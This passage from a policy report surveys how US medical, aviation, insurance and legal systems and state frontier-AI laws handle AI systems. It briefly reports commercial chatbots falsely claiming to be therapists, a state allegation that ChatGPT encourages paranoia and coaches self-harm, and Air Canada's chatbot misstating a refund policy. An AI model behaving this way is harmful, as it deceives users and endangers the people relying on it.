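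| Triage in an emergency department | Yes | No time to review |
| Draft report written from an X-ray | Yes | It analyses an image |

The American framework is ahead of the EU's AI Act on triage tools. The FDA already lists a stroke triage algorithm as an example of a device, while EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for such tools.

### Generative devices stay inside the framework

Unlike the US bank agencies, the FDA has not excluded generative AI. Some generative tools fall outside its authority because of what they do or what their makers claim, but so would conventional software with the same function and claims. Congress wrote the test for which software falls outside six years before ChatGPT was released. Makary had AI in mind when he announced the January changes, but they apply to software built with any technique.

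Generative tools that do count as devices remain under the FDA's rules. In a briefing for its advisers, the FDA wrote that its oversight of such devices "shares many similarities" with its approach to AI devices in general. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper about generative AI devices, and in the accompanying news release it acknowledged that they "may introduce unique risks" (FDA, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives reasons familiar from banking: open-ended questions, varying answers and models that belong to another company.

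According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not seem to want a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. It proposes to rate each function on two scales, one running from giving information to acting without a human, and the other measuring what could happen if somebody relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains a leaflet would rank low on both, and one that changes a drug dose by itself would rank high. The OCC reached much the same idea for banks in November.

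The FDA is also considering tests modelled on the way doctors qualify, which it calls a "competency-based approach" in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. A medical school can't examine a student on every patient she will ever meet, so it sets exams, supervises her early work and relies on others to report problems later. The analogy has limits, because a doctor changes little in the month after passing, but a supplier may replace the model in that time.

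Big AI suppliers disclose little, a problem that banks have not solved. Under another proposal, a model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA, and a company that builds a device on the model could refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in an interview with MedTech Dive to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company that uses it. But filing would be voluntary, and a developer with plenty of other customers may have little reason to do it.

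The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* contains questions and possible approaches, not rules. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is not proposing any policy change, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It also doesn't say which generative tools are devices. Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices generally in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years after that.

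The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*), including some from patients, providers and manufacturers (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to apply them only to software that is legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Patient advocates want a broader scope. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

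By then, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had met twice on the subject, discussing the full life cycle of generative AI devices in 2024 and digital mental health devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. At the second meeting, experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The August paper is about devices, so it doesn't address most of the products that worried these experts.

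### Whether any generative device has been authorised

After the August paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with a generative AI component. Yet McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance on 25 June for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

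The public record supports a narrower claim than UpDoc's. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), an entry in its database of cleared devices, shows that the agency cleared UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator on 23 December 2025. A 510(k) is an application to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Here the older device was d-Nav, which calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes.

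According to the FDA's decision summary, a health professional first sets a treatment plan for each patient. A "Conversation Service" then talks to the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service" runs behind it. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such applications, concludes that fixed rules probably calculate the dose while the language model collects facts and delivers the result. The FDA's documents don't name any language model. Innolitics could not tell whether the June announcement referred to the December clearance or to a newer one.

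The two statements can probably be reconciled if the FDA regards UpDoc as a calculator with a conversational interface. If so, the company got a language model to patients by keeping it out of the dosing decision. This prevents the model from inventing a dose, but leaves the smaller risk of recording a patient's answer incorrectly. If a patient says her glucose was 140 and the software records 240, the formula will work correctly but give the wrong dose. The 510(k) summary lists no clinical testing, although Stanford researchers had earlier run a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant that seems to be the product's predecessor.

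Other products are borderline. In September the FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that uses a foundation model to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool doesn't write text, whereas software that drafts the radiologist's report is clearly generative. In November the FDA gave one such product a "breakthrough" designation, according to its maker's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), but that status does not authorise its sale.

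One generative AI product, Limbic's Unpacked, is on sale as a device without authorisation. It provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice. The FDA admitted it to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. Innolitics expects Limbic to use those data in a later application. Unlike an exclusion, this waiver for a named firm gives the FDA results.

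### What people get from health chatbots

Many people already ask chatbots about their health. At the 2025 advisory meeting, Agnew cited a study in the journal JMIR Mental Health in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health.

The most useful test of symptom advice is a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2025. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35% and did no better than the control group at either task.

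The models contained much more useful information than users got out of them. People left out important symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants weren't ill, so the trial measured errors, not injuries. But it suggests that a developer can't show a health chatbot is safe by reporting its exam scores, since the errors arise in the conversation.

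Estimating how often chatbots injure people is much harder. Device makers must report serious injuries to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce that rule against makers of wellness products, and the rule doesn't cover general chatbots at all. Excluding a product from the framework therefore also removes one of the main ways anyone would learn that the exclusion was a mistake.

Other bodies can act where the FDA doesn't, but none of them checks a general chatbot's medical advice before the public uses it. In its wellness guidance, the FDA says it may consult the Consumer Product Safety Commission on whether a product is a device or a consumer product. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that advertises falsely, and injured users can sue. States can legislate, as Illinois did in 2025 when it barred AI from providing therapy. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili,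 told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face a patchwork of rules, bad actors and reactionary responses.

Hospitals do some of their own checking of the AI they use, but people who use a chatbot at home have no hospital to check it for them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely, but that nobody has settled who must make sure a tool keeps working. She thinks vendors should, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening."

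### Why aircraft software is hard to learn from data

Aviation authorities demand far more evidence than the FDA does. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, engineers write down what a system must do and break this into smaller requirements until each one corresponds to a piece of code. They then test both the requirements and the code, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement, since code without one shouldn't be there.

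Authorities rely on this method partly because testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough. For a failure that could destroy a large aircraft, the usual target is less than one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, used earlier for the bank's chatbot, showing this would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

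Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system that finds the runway and guides the aircraft to it. A neural network, software that learns from examples, can do this well. But its code is short and mostly multiplies numbers. Processing a single photograph may run nearly all of it, so tests that run every line provide almost no evidence that the system works correctly. Its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement any given one serves.

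The requirement to recognise a runway is also hard to write precisely, because nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that counts as one in drizzle, at dusk or under half-melted snow. Engineers use photographs instead. These training data partly replace written requirements, so an authority has to ask whether they include enough examples of such conditions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has accepted for some years that the old method can't fully cover machine learning. In a 2021 draft of its first guidance on the subject, EASA conceded that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough, and that designers may have to deal with the remaining risk in another way. For the runway camera, they might add a conventional program that compares the camera's output with the aircraft's satellite position and overrides that output if the two disagree.

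### Which kinds of AI the aviation proposals leave out

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

The November 2025 proposal covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "runway", and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without labels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI. The proposal therefore leaves out language models, along with several techniques that are not usually called frontier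 AI.

EASA also limits the proposal by how much authority the AI has, covering AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2), but not more autonomous systems. Airlines can't use the excluded systems in a role that needs certification, whereas American banks may use the agents that their guidance leaves out.

EASA has postponed generative AI rather than rejected it, and its position could change soon. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). It also planned a third edition of its technical guidance and a wider technical scope by 2027, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

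The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes a different distinction, between "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in flight. A system that keeps learning changes after an inspector has approved it, and two aircraft of the same model may behave differently because they have flown different routes. The distinction doesn't by itself rule out a language model, since its developer can freeze it.

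SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have been drafting a joint standard for AI in aircraft and in ground systems such as air traffic control. Drafts covered only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. Language models would fit badly under such a standard even if they stopped learning before entering service, because they learn mostly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text. It would also be hard to define a "complete" set of training data for a system that can discuss anything.

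An airline can still use a chatbot to rebook passengers, and a new technique on board is not absolutely forbidden. A manufacturer can try to agree special conditions with the authority for one design, and test pilots can fly experimental aircraft. But the manufacturer would have to invent a way of proving safety, persuade the authority to accept it, and pay for the attempt without knowing whether it will succeed.

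### The price of each default

Excluding a technology from the rules permits its use in medical software but blocks it in aircraft, because only aircraft need approval by default. A company may sell software unless a rule requires approval, so it can sell a tool that falls outside the definition of a medical device without seeking approval. An aircraft may not carry passengers until it is approved, and if the approval rules exclude a technique, an aircraft that relies on it has no way to qualify. Banks need no licence for a chatbot, so for them exclusion permits use, as it does for medical software.

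When an exclusion permits use, people get the benefits early. People who have to wait days to see a doctor can ask a chatbot right away, and some will go to hospital sooner because of the answer. Doctors get help with guidelines they have no time to reread. But wrong answers also reach the public before anyone has measured how common they are, and most of the people harmed by them don't know that nobody has checked.

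When an exclusion blocks use, the harm is harder to see. As an example with invented figures, suppose a runway camera would prevent one serious accident every five years across the world's airlines, and certification takes four years longer than it needs to. The delay would lead to an expected 0.8 serious accidents. No investigator will report on that harm, because nobody can identify the flight the camera would have saved. Nobody seems to have published real figures for AI in aircraft. EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety while bringing benefits in innovation and efficiency.

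The case for blocking is nevertheless strong in aviation. Airliners are already extremely safe, so a new system could make them much less safe but only slightly safer, and a single fault could be in every aircraft of the same type. The man with the tight chest, by contrast, may have no good alternative at eleven at night. Even a mediocre chatbot could help him if he would otherwise do nothing, though it could kill him if he uses it instead of calling a nurse.

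In American medicine, exclusion permits some uses of generative AI and blocks others, and companies choose their products accordingly. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies stick to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that turns a user's readings into wellness recommendations, and said the feature didn't require an application to the FDA.

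A company that wants to diagnose disease with a language model, and is willing to run trials to prove that it works, must go through an FDA approval process that had produced no acknowledged generative device by this autumn. A company that sells a general chatbot can answer the same patients' questions today, as long as it doesn't claim that the chatbot answers them well. This rewards modest claims more than careful testing. The FDA could reduce the problem by reviewing chatbots that people plainly use for medical advice, or by speeding up approval for companies that bring evidence. The TEMPO pilot is a small step toward the second. The first would probably require the FDA to consider how people use a product as well as what its maker claims, and the agency has not yet said whether it will.

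## What insurers, courts and laws on AI developers cover

The FDA doesn't review a general chatbot before people ask it about chest pain, and no federal supervisor has told American banks how to test a loan assistant. Other institutions might control these risks instead. Insurers could charge careless firms more, courts could make firms pay for the harm they cause, and three states have passed laws on the companies that train the most powerful models. If insurance, lawsuits and state laws worked well enough, leaving AI out of a sector's risk framework would do little harm.

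### Insurers wrote exclusions of their own

People often expect insurers to manage new risks, because an insurer loses money when its customers are careless. It has a reason to inspect them and charge more where it finds problems, as it does for a factory without sprinklers. On this theory, a bank that reran its chatbot tests after every update would pay a lower premium.

Many American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. In the past, these policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) says lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it with the early days of hacking. About twenty years ago, insurers found they were paying for data breaches they had never priced into their premiums, so they added exclusions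 and sold separate cyber policies.

The AI exclusions came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard wording most general liability insurers build on. ISO published its generative AI forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. They are endorsements, which are amendments an insurer can choose to add to a policy. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

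The forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. An insurer might argue that "responses" includes the score a fraud detector returns, although people in banking would not call the detector generative.

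The exclusion applies to any claim "arising out of" generative AI, however small the AI's part was. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that job. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* notes that the exclusion applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it. Courts may read the wording more narrowly, but there had been no leading case by July, when Lathrop GPM partner Alana McMullin spoke to the trade press.

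Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, defends them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), saying that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". This is a fair point, because a restaurant that writes its menus with a chatbot still needs cover for customers who slip on the floor, and a policy that excludes AI is better for it than no policy.

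Banks probably lose less coverage from the ISO forms than they might fear. General liability policies don't usually cover financial losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that misstates an overdraft fee. Even without the forms, these policies would seldom have paid for a wrong loan decision, though American Banker cites the forms when it warns that the insurance behind banks' AI may no longer exist.

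The more serious exclusion for a bank is the "absolute" one that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced last year for professional liability and directors' and officers' insurance. It removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It also applies to a firm's policies and procedures on AI and to any breach of duty in using it. A director accused of failing to supervise the bank's AI could therefore have no cover.

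### How many insurers use the exclusions

Insurers file new wording with each state's insurance regulator. In some states they may use the wording unless the regulator rejects it within a set time. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites data from Insuraviews, which tracks these filings, showing that regulators had approved over 41% and refused fewer than 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures cover different sets of filings, and the lower one may include many that were still pending.

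The states that did refuse the exclusions objected that the wording was too broad, that it defined generative AI badly or not at all, or that it conflicted with new state laws on AI. One of the Insuraviews presenters thinks regulators see the exclusions as "a standard risk management tool". Regulators were reviewing contract wording, and the process didn't require anyone to ask who would check the AI once the insurer no longer had a stake in it.

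Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 49 states creates 49 records, and it may then attach the form to every policy it sells or to none. Big "I" calls such filings a "back-pocket tool". The headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) is therefore mistaken, because it counts filings as policies.

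Lam didn't know how many insurers were using the forms. In September, a think tank reported that most insurers' policy wording still didn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Many insurers have prepared to exclude generative AI, but nobody seems to know how many customers have lost cover.

### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers have little loss history for AI, and one fault can produce thousands of claims at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated camera on a production line could pass an entire defective batch before anyone noticed.

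To see why this matters so much to an insurer, suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It should expect 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the firms' faults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. Premiums of $12,000 per firm would bring in $120 million, enough to cover claims in nearly every year.

If all 10,000 firms rent the same language model, and a fault in it hits either all of them or none, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But in one year out of a hundred, the insurer owes $10 billion. Inspecting each firm more closely wouldn't help much, because the fault is in the supplier's model.

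Insurers can survive such a year by capping each payment, as the separate AI policies now on sale do. PYMNTS lists Munich Re and several startups as sellers, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. As of August, no state-licensed insurer offered a standard product to replace the excluded cover, which makes switching to separate AI cover harder for small firms than switching to cyber insurance was.

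Not all the new sellers of AI insurance want to inspect their customers. Testudo, which planned to sell through the Lloyd's market in London, covers financial loss and injury from AI errors at firms that use a vendor's system. It told agents that its policy would not involve invasive, time-consuming audits. Customers will like that, but an insurer would use an audit to find out whether, for example, a bank had tested its chatbot. Testudo also declined, at least at first, to insure AI developers because it considered them covered by existing technology policies.

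The Insuraviews presenters expect insurers to relax some exclusions and restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can have audited. That would roughly match what the theory predicts. So far, insurers have acted more like the bank agencies did in April, setting generative AI aside while they decide how to handle it. Insurers at least have a commercial reason to return to it, because they earn nothing from risks they exclude.

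### What courts can do after the harm

A firm without insurance is still responsible for what it does with AI. American Banker writes that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the system, though it names no case. The best-known decision is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. The airline's policy, elsewhere on the same website, did not allow this.

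Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded the customer about C$800, including interest and fees. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, including American ones. But it is hard to see why a bank should be treated more leniently if its chatbot misstates a fee.

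Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

A bank that compensates a customer for an AI assistant's mistake may recover little from the vendor. According to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for an assistant whose mistakes cost it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000.

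One advantage of liability for a new technology is that a court judges a mistake that has already happened, while a validator has to guess which mistakes will matter. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and negligence law applied without anyone having foreseen chatbots when writing it.

But liability works badly for small losses spread over many people. If a bank's chatbot makes 1,000 errors in a million conversations and each error costs a customer $35, the customers lose $35,000 in total, but hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $35. If one in twenty notices and gets a refund, the bank pays $1,750. That is probably less than the cost of having people mark 3,000 test conversations, so a bank that worried only about being sued would skip the test.

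Liability also works badly where the harm is severe but hard to trace. The family of a patient who died after waiting too long in an emergency department may never learn that software ranked the case as minor. If they do, they must still show that a careful hospital would have caught the fault.

The missing frameworks also affect liability, because a court deciding what reasonable care requires can look at what the industry and its regulators consider good practice. A lawyer can point to the April guidance in a case about a large bank's credit scorecard, but it doesn't help in a case about a chatbot, so each side will bring experts to argue about what the bank should have tested. Courts may take their standard from the Treasury-backed framework, though the firms it describes helped to write it.

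### The states' lawsuits

A state attorney general can sue over thousands of small harms at once, which solves part of the problem with individual claims. Kentucky's suit this year against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging negligence, deceptive practices and breaches of product liability law (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

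Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

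The claim about medical advice concerns the kind of product that the FDA leaves alone. Consumer law applies whether or not a maker offers its product as a medical tool, so the states can sue if the company misled people about the product's safety. But they sued nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, when it had almost half of the American market, according to the lawsuits.

A win would also bind only OpenAI. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms, but the safety measures it accepted did not apply to its competitors. OpenAI says it would prefer policies for "the entire AI industry". Any defendant would have reason to say so, but OpenAI is right that a lawsuit can't set rules for a whole industry.

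Some of the states suing OpenAI want more than compensation and safer settings. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. That amounts to asking a state judge for an approval scheme. The judge would have no technical staff and would have to decide, on evidence from two opposing parties, what counts as a demonstration, which AI researchers themselves don't agree on.

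### Laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the courts can by giving developers duties that apply before anything goes wrong. All three put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York aligned several key definitions with California's when it finalised its RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois passed SB 315 in July.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
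|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the Senate's version |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the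 risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. Penalties run up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

Illinois adds an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, which may overstate its scope. In the Senate's version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements and assesses its internal controls. A developer that followed a weak framework exactly could pass. Still, the auditor would see unredacted documents and could not have a financial interest in the developer, so the audit would be more independent than the assurances banks get from suppliers themselves. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations,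 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These laws do little about how a hospital uses a model. An emergency department's triage assistant might run on a frontier model and rank heart attacks as minor whenever the nurse uses a certain abbreviation. If the developer has published its framework and its report on the model, it has met its duties. The hospital has no duties under these laws because it didn't train the model.

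However many people are hurt, California counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A model that misreads an abbreviation does none of these things, even if it makes the mistake in a hundred hospitals.

The law is slightly more relevant to banks. Its definition would cover an unsupervised agent that stole more than $1 billion in one incident, but not one that wrongly refused 10,000 mortgages. New York has placed its new office in the department that supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, so officials in the same department may soon read an AI lab's incident reports and examine the banks that use that lab's models. The RAISE Act doesn't require them to connect the two, but they could.

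The laws may not last in their present form. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. A win for the task force would remove duties on developers without changing the position of hospitals and banks.

### What developers' own frameworks add

The largest developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in the statute but found that some of them were not reporting consistently or fully enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also relies on documents that developers write about themselves.

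SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, from capability thresholds to incident response, but the developer still decides what the framework says about them, including where to set the thresholds. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law improves on a purely voluntary document because the state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own commitments.

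These documents are of some use to a deployer, because the report that accompanies a new model must state its intended uses and any general restrictions, and give the public a way to contact the developer. A bank's validator could check the report to see whether the developer advises against using the model for credit decisions. But the validator won't find out from these documents how often the model misclassifies a borrower whose debt payments are 40% of income, because the framework is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

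Publishing a framework could also protect developers from liability in court. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That would be a bad deal for the public, which would lose the right to compensation for a disaster caused by carelessness in return for documents the developer wrote itself. The Senate's version of SB 315 instead leaves all existing rights and remedies in place.

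None of these bodies routinely checks, before launch, whether one bank's or hospital's system does its own job well.

| | What it covers | When it acts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurers | Losses that the policy doesn't exclude | When selling the policy, and after a claim | Generative AI, wherever the insurer attaches an exclusion |
| Private lawsuits | Harm that a person can notice, trace and prove | After the harm, often by years | Small losses, and harm that nobody connects to AI |
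| State attorneys general | Deception and unfair treatment of many consumers | After complaints build up | Companies they have not sued |
| State laws on frontier developers | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | Around release, at regular reviews and after serious incidents | Ordinary errors, and the banks and hospitals that use the models |
| Developers' own frameworks | The dangers a developer decides to test for | Before release and when the developer updates them | How well the model performs a particular customer's task |

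## Whether to wait before regulating a new technology

Insurers and courts seldom check an ordinary AI system before its launch, and state laws on AI developers seldom require such a check, so a regulator that waits can't count on them to check systems in the meantime. Waiting may still be right if a rule written now would be a bad one. Scholars were debating when to regulate new technologies long before banks had chatbots.

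Many papers on whether to wait before regulating a new technology start from the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control "has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, a bank that tries out an AI complaints agent this year can drop it next month, but it can't drop it in 2028 if it has closed its complaints department by then.

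### The case for waiting

Wu (2011) makes the best-known legal argument against early rules in *Agency Threats*. Wu argues that when an industry is changing fast, an agency that writes a formal rule makes "law likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts". Wu prefers that the agency issue threats, meaning warning letters, speeches and private meetings that tell firms what it may act against, because it can drop a threat when the facts change. Wu finds these informal methods much harder to justify in settled industries.

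Wu rejects ignoring a new industry because that "surrenders any public oversight or input" at what may be a critical time. Wu doesn't count "mere policy guidelines" as threats, since a threat has to warn firms of possible action. By that standard, the US bank agencies' April guidance was close to the opposite of a threat, because it promised no criticism. The questions examiners put to banks in June and October are closer to what Wu had in mind.

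Other writers would postpone rules against AI catastrophes in particular. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they reason that the danger is neither imminent nor likely, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. The paper itself argues that states must regulate, and it cites the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. This dispute has little bearing on a chatbot that misstates an overdraft fee, because that kind of error is easy to foresee without a theory of superintelligence.

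Economics offers a more precise argument for waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to adopt AI, and finds that expecting faster progress can make waiting more attractive than before relative to full deployment today, because next year's system will be better. But what the firm learns by using this year's system can outweigh the gain from waiting. The model is about firms, but the second finding seems to apply to regulators too. A regulator that tries out rules on a few cases will know more in two years than one that only waits.

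### The case against

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) replies to Wu that a tentative first response can become a weak default. Regulators get used to it, and often only a tragedy or other massive failure makes them reconsider. His main example is the FDA's early approach to computerised medical devices, which relied on informal statements and became outdated as computers changed radically. Cortez accepts threats only as a short-term step towards binding rules, and cites the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which turned its informal principles for internet providers into regulations.

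That example is less encouraging than it sounds, because threats let the FCC postpone finding out whether it had any authority. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) recounts how the FCC's chairman announced four "Internet Freedoms" in a 2004 speech, after which the commission investigated a small telephone company and obtained a $15,000 payment. When the FCC later moved against Comcast, a much bigger provider, a federal court held in 2010 that the commission lacked the legal power to do so.

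Brito also thinks Wu is wrong to limit the choice to a lasting rule or neglect, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin writing a rule and abandon it. This seems right, and it counts against the approach of the bank agencies, which settled the scope of their guidance first and planned to ask questions afterwards.

Delay also makes regulation politically harder. According to *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, and while they collect it, the young industry consolidates and gains the influence to block the rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive because those rules would help supply the evidence, as a duty to report injuries would for general chatbots.

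The dilemma is probably less severe than Collingridge's summary suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A novel factory, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up, and catching up late works as long as the damage in the meantime isn't irreversible. The harder cases include technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities, a description that fits large language models. Even so, many of the harms these models cause are familiar, such as misstating a fee.

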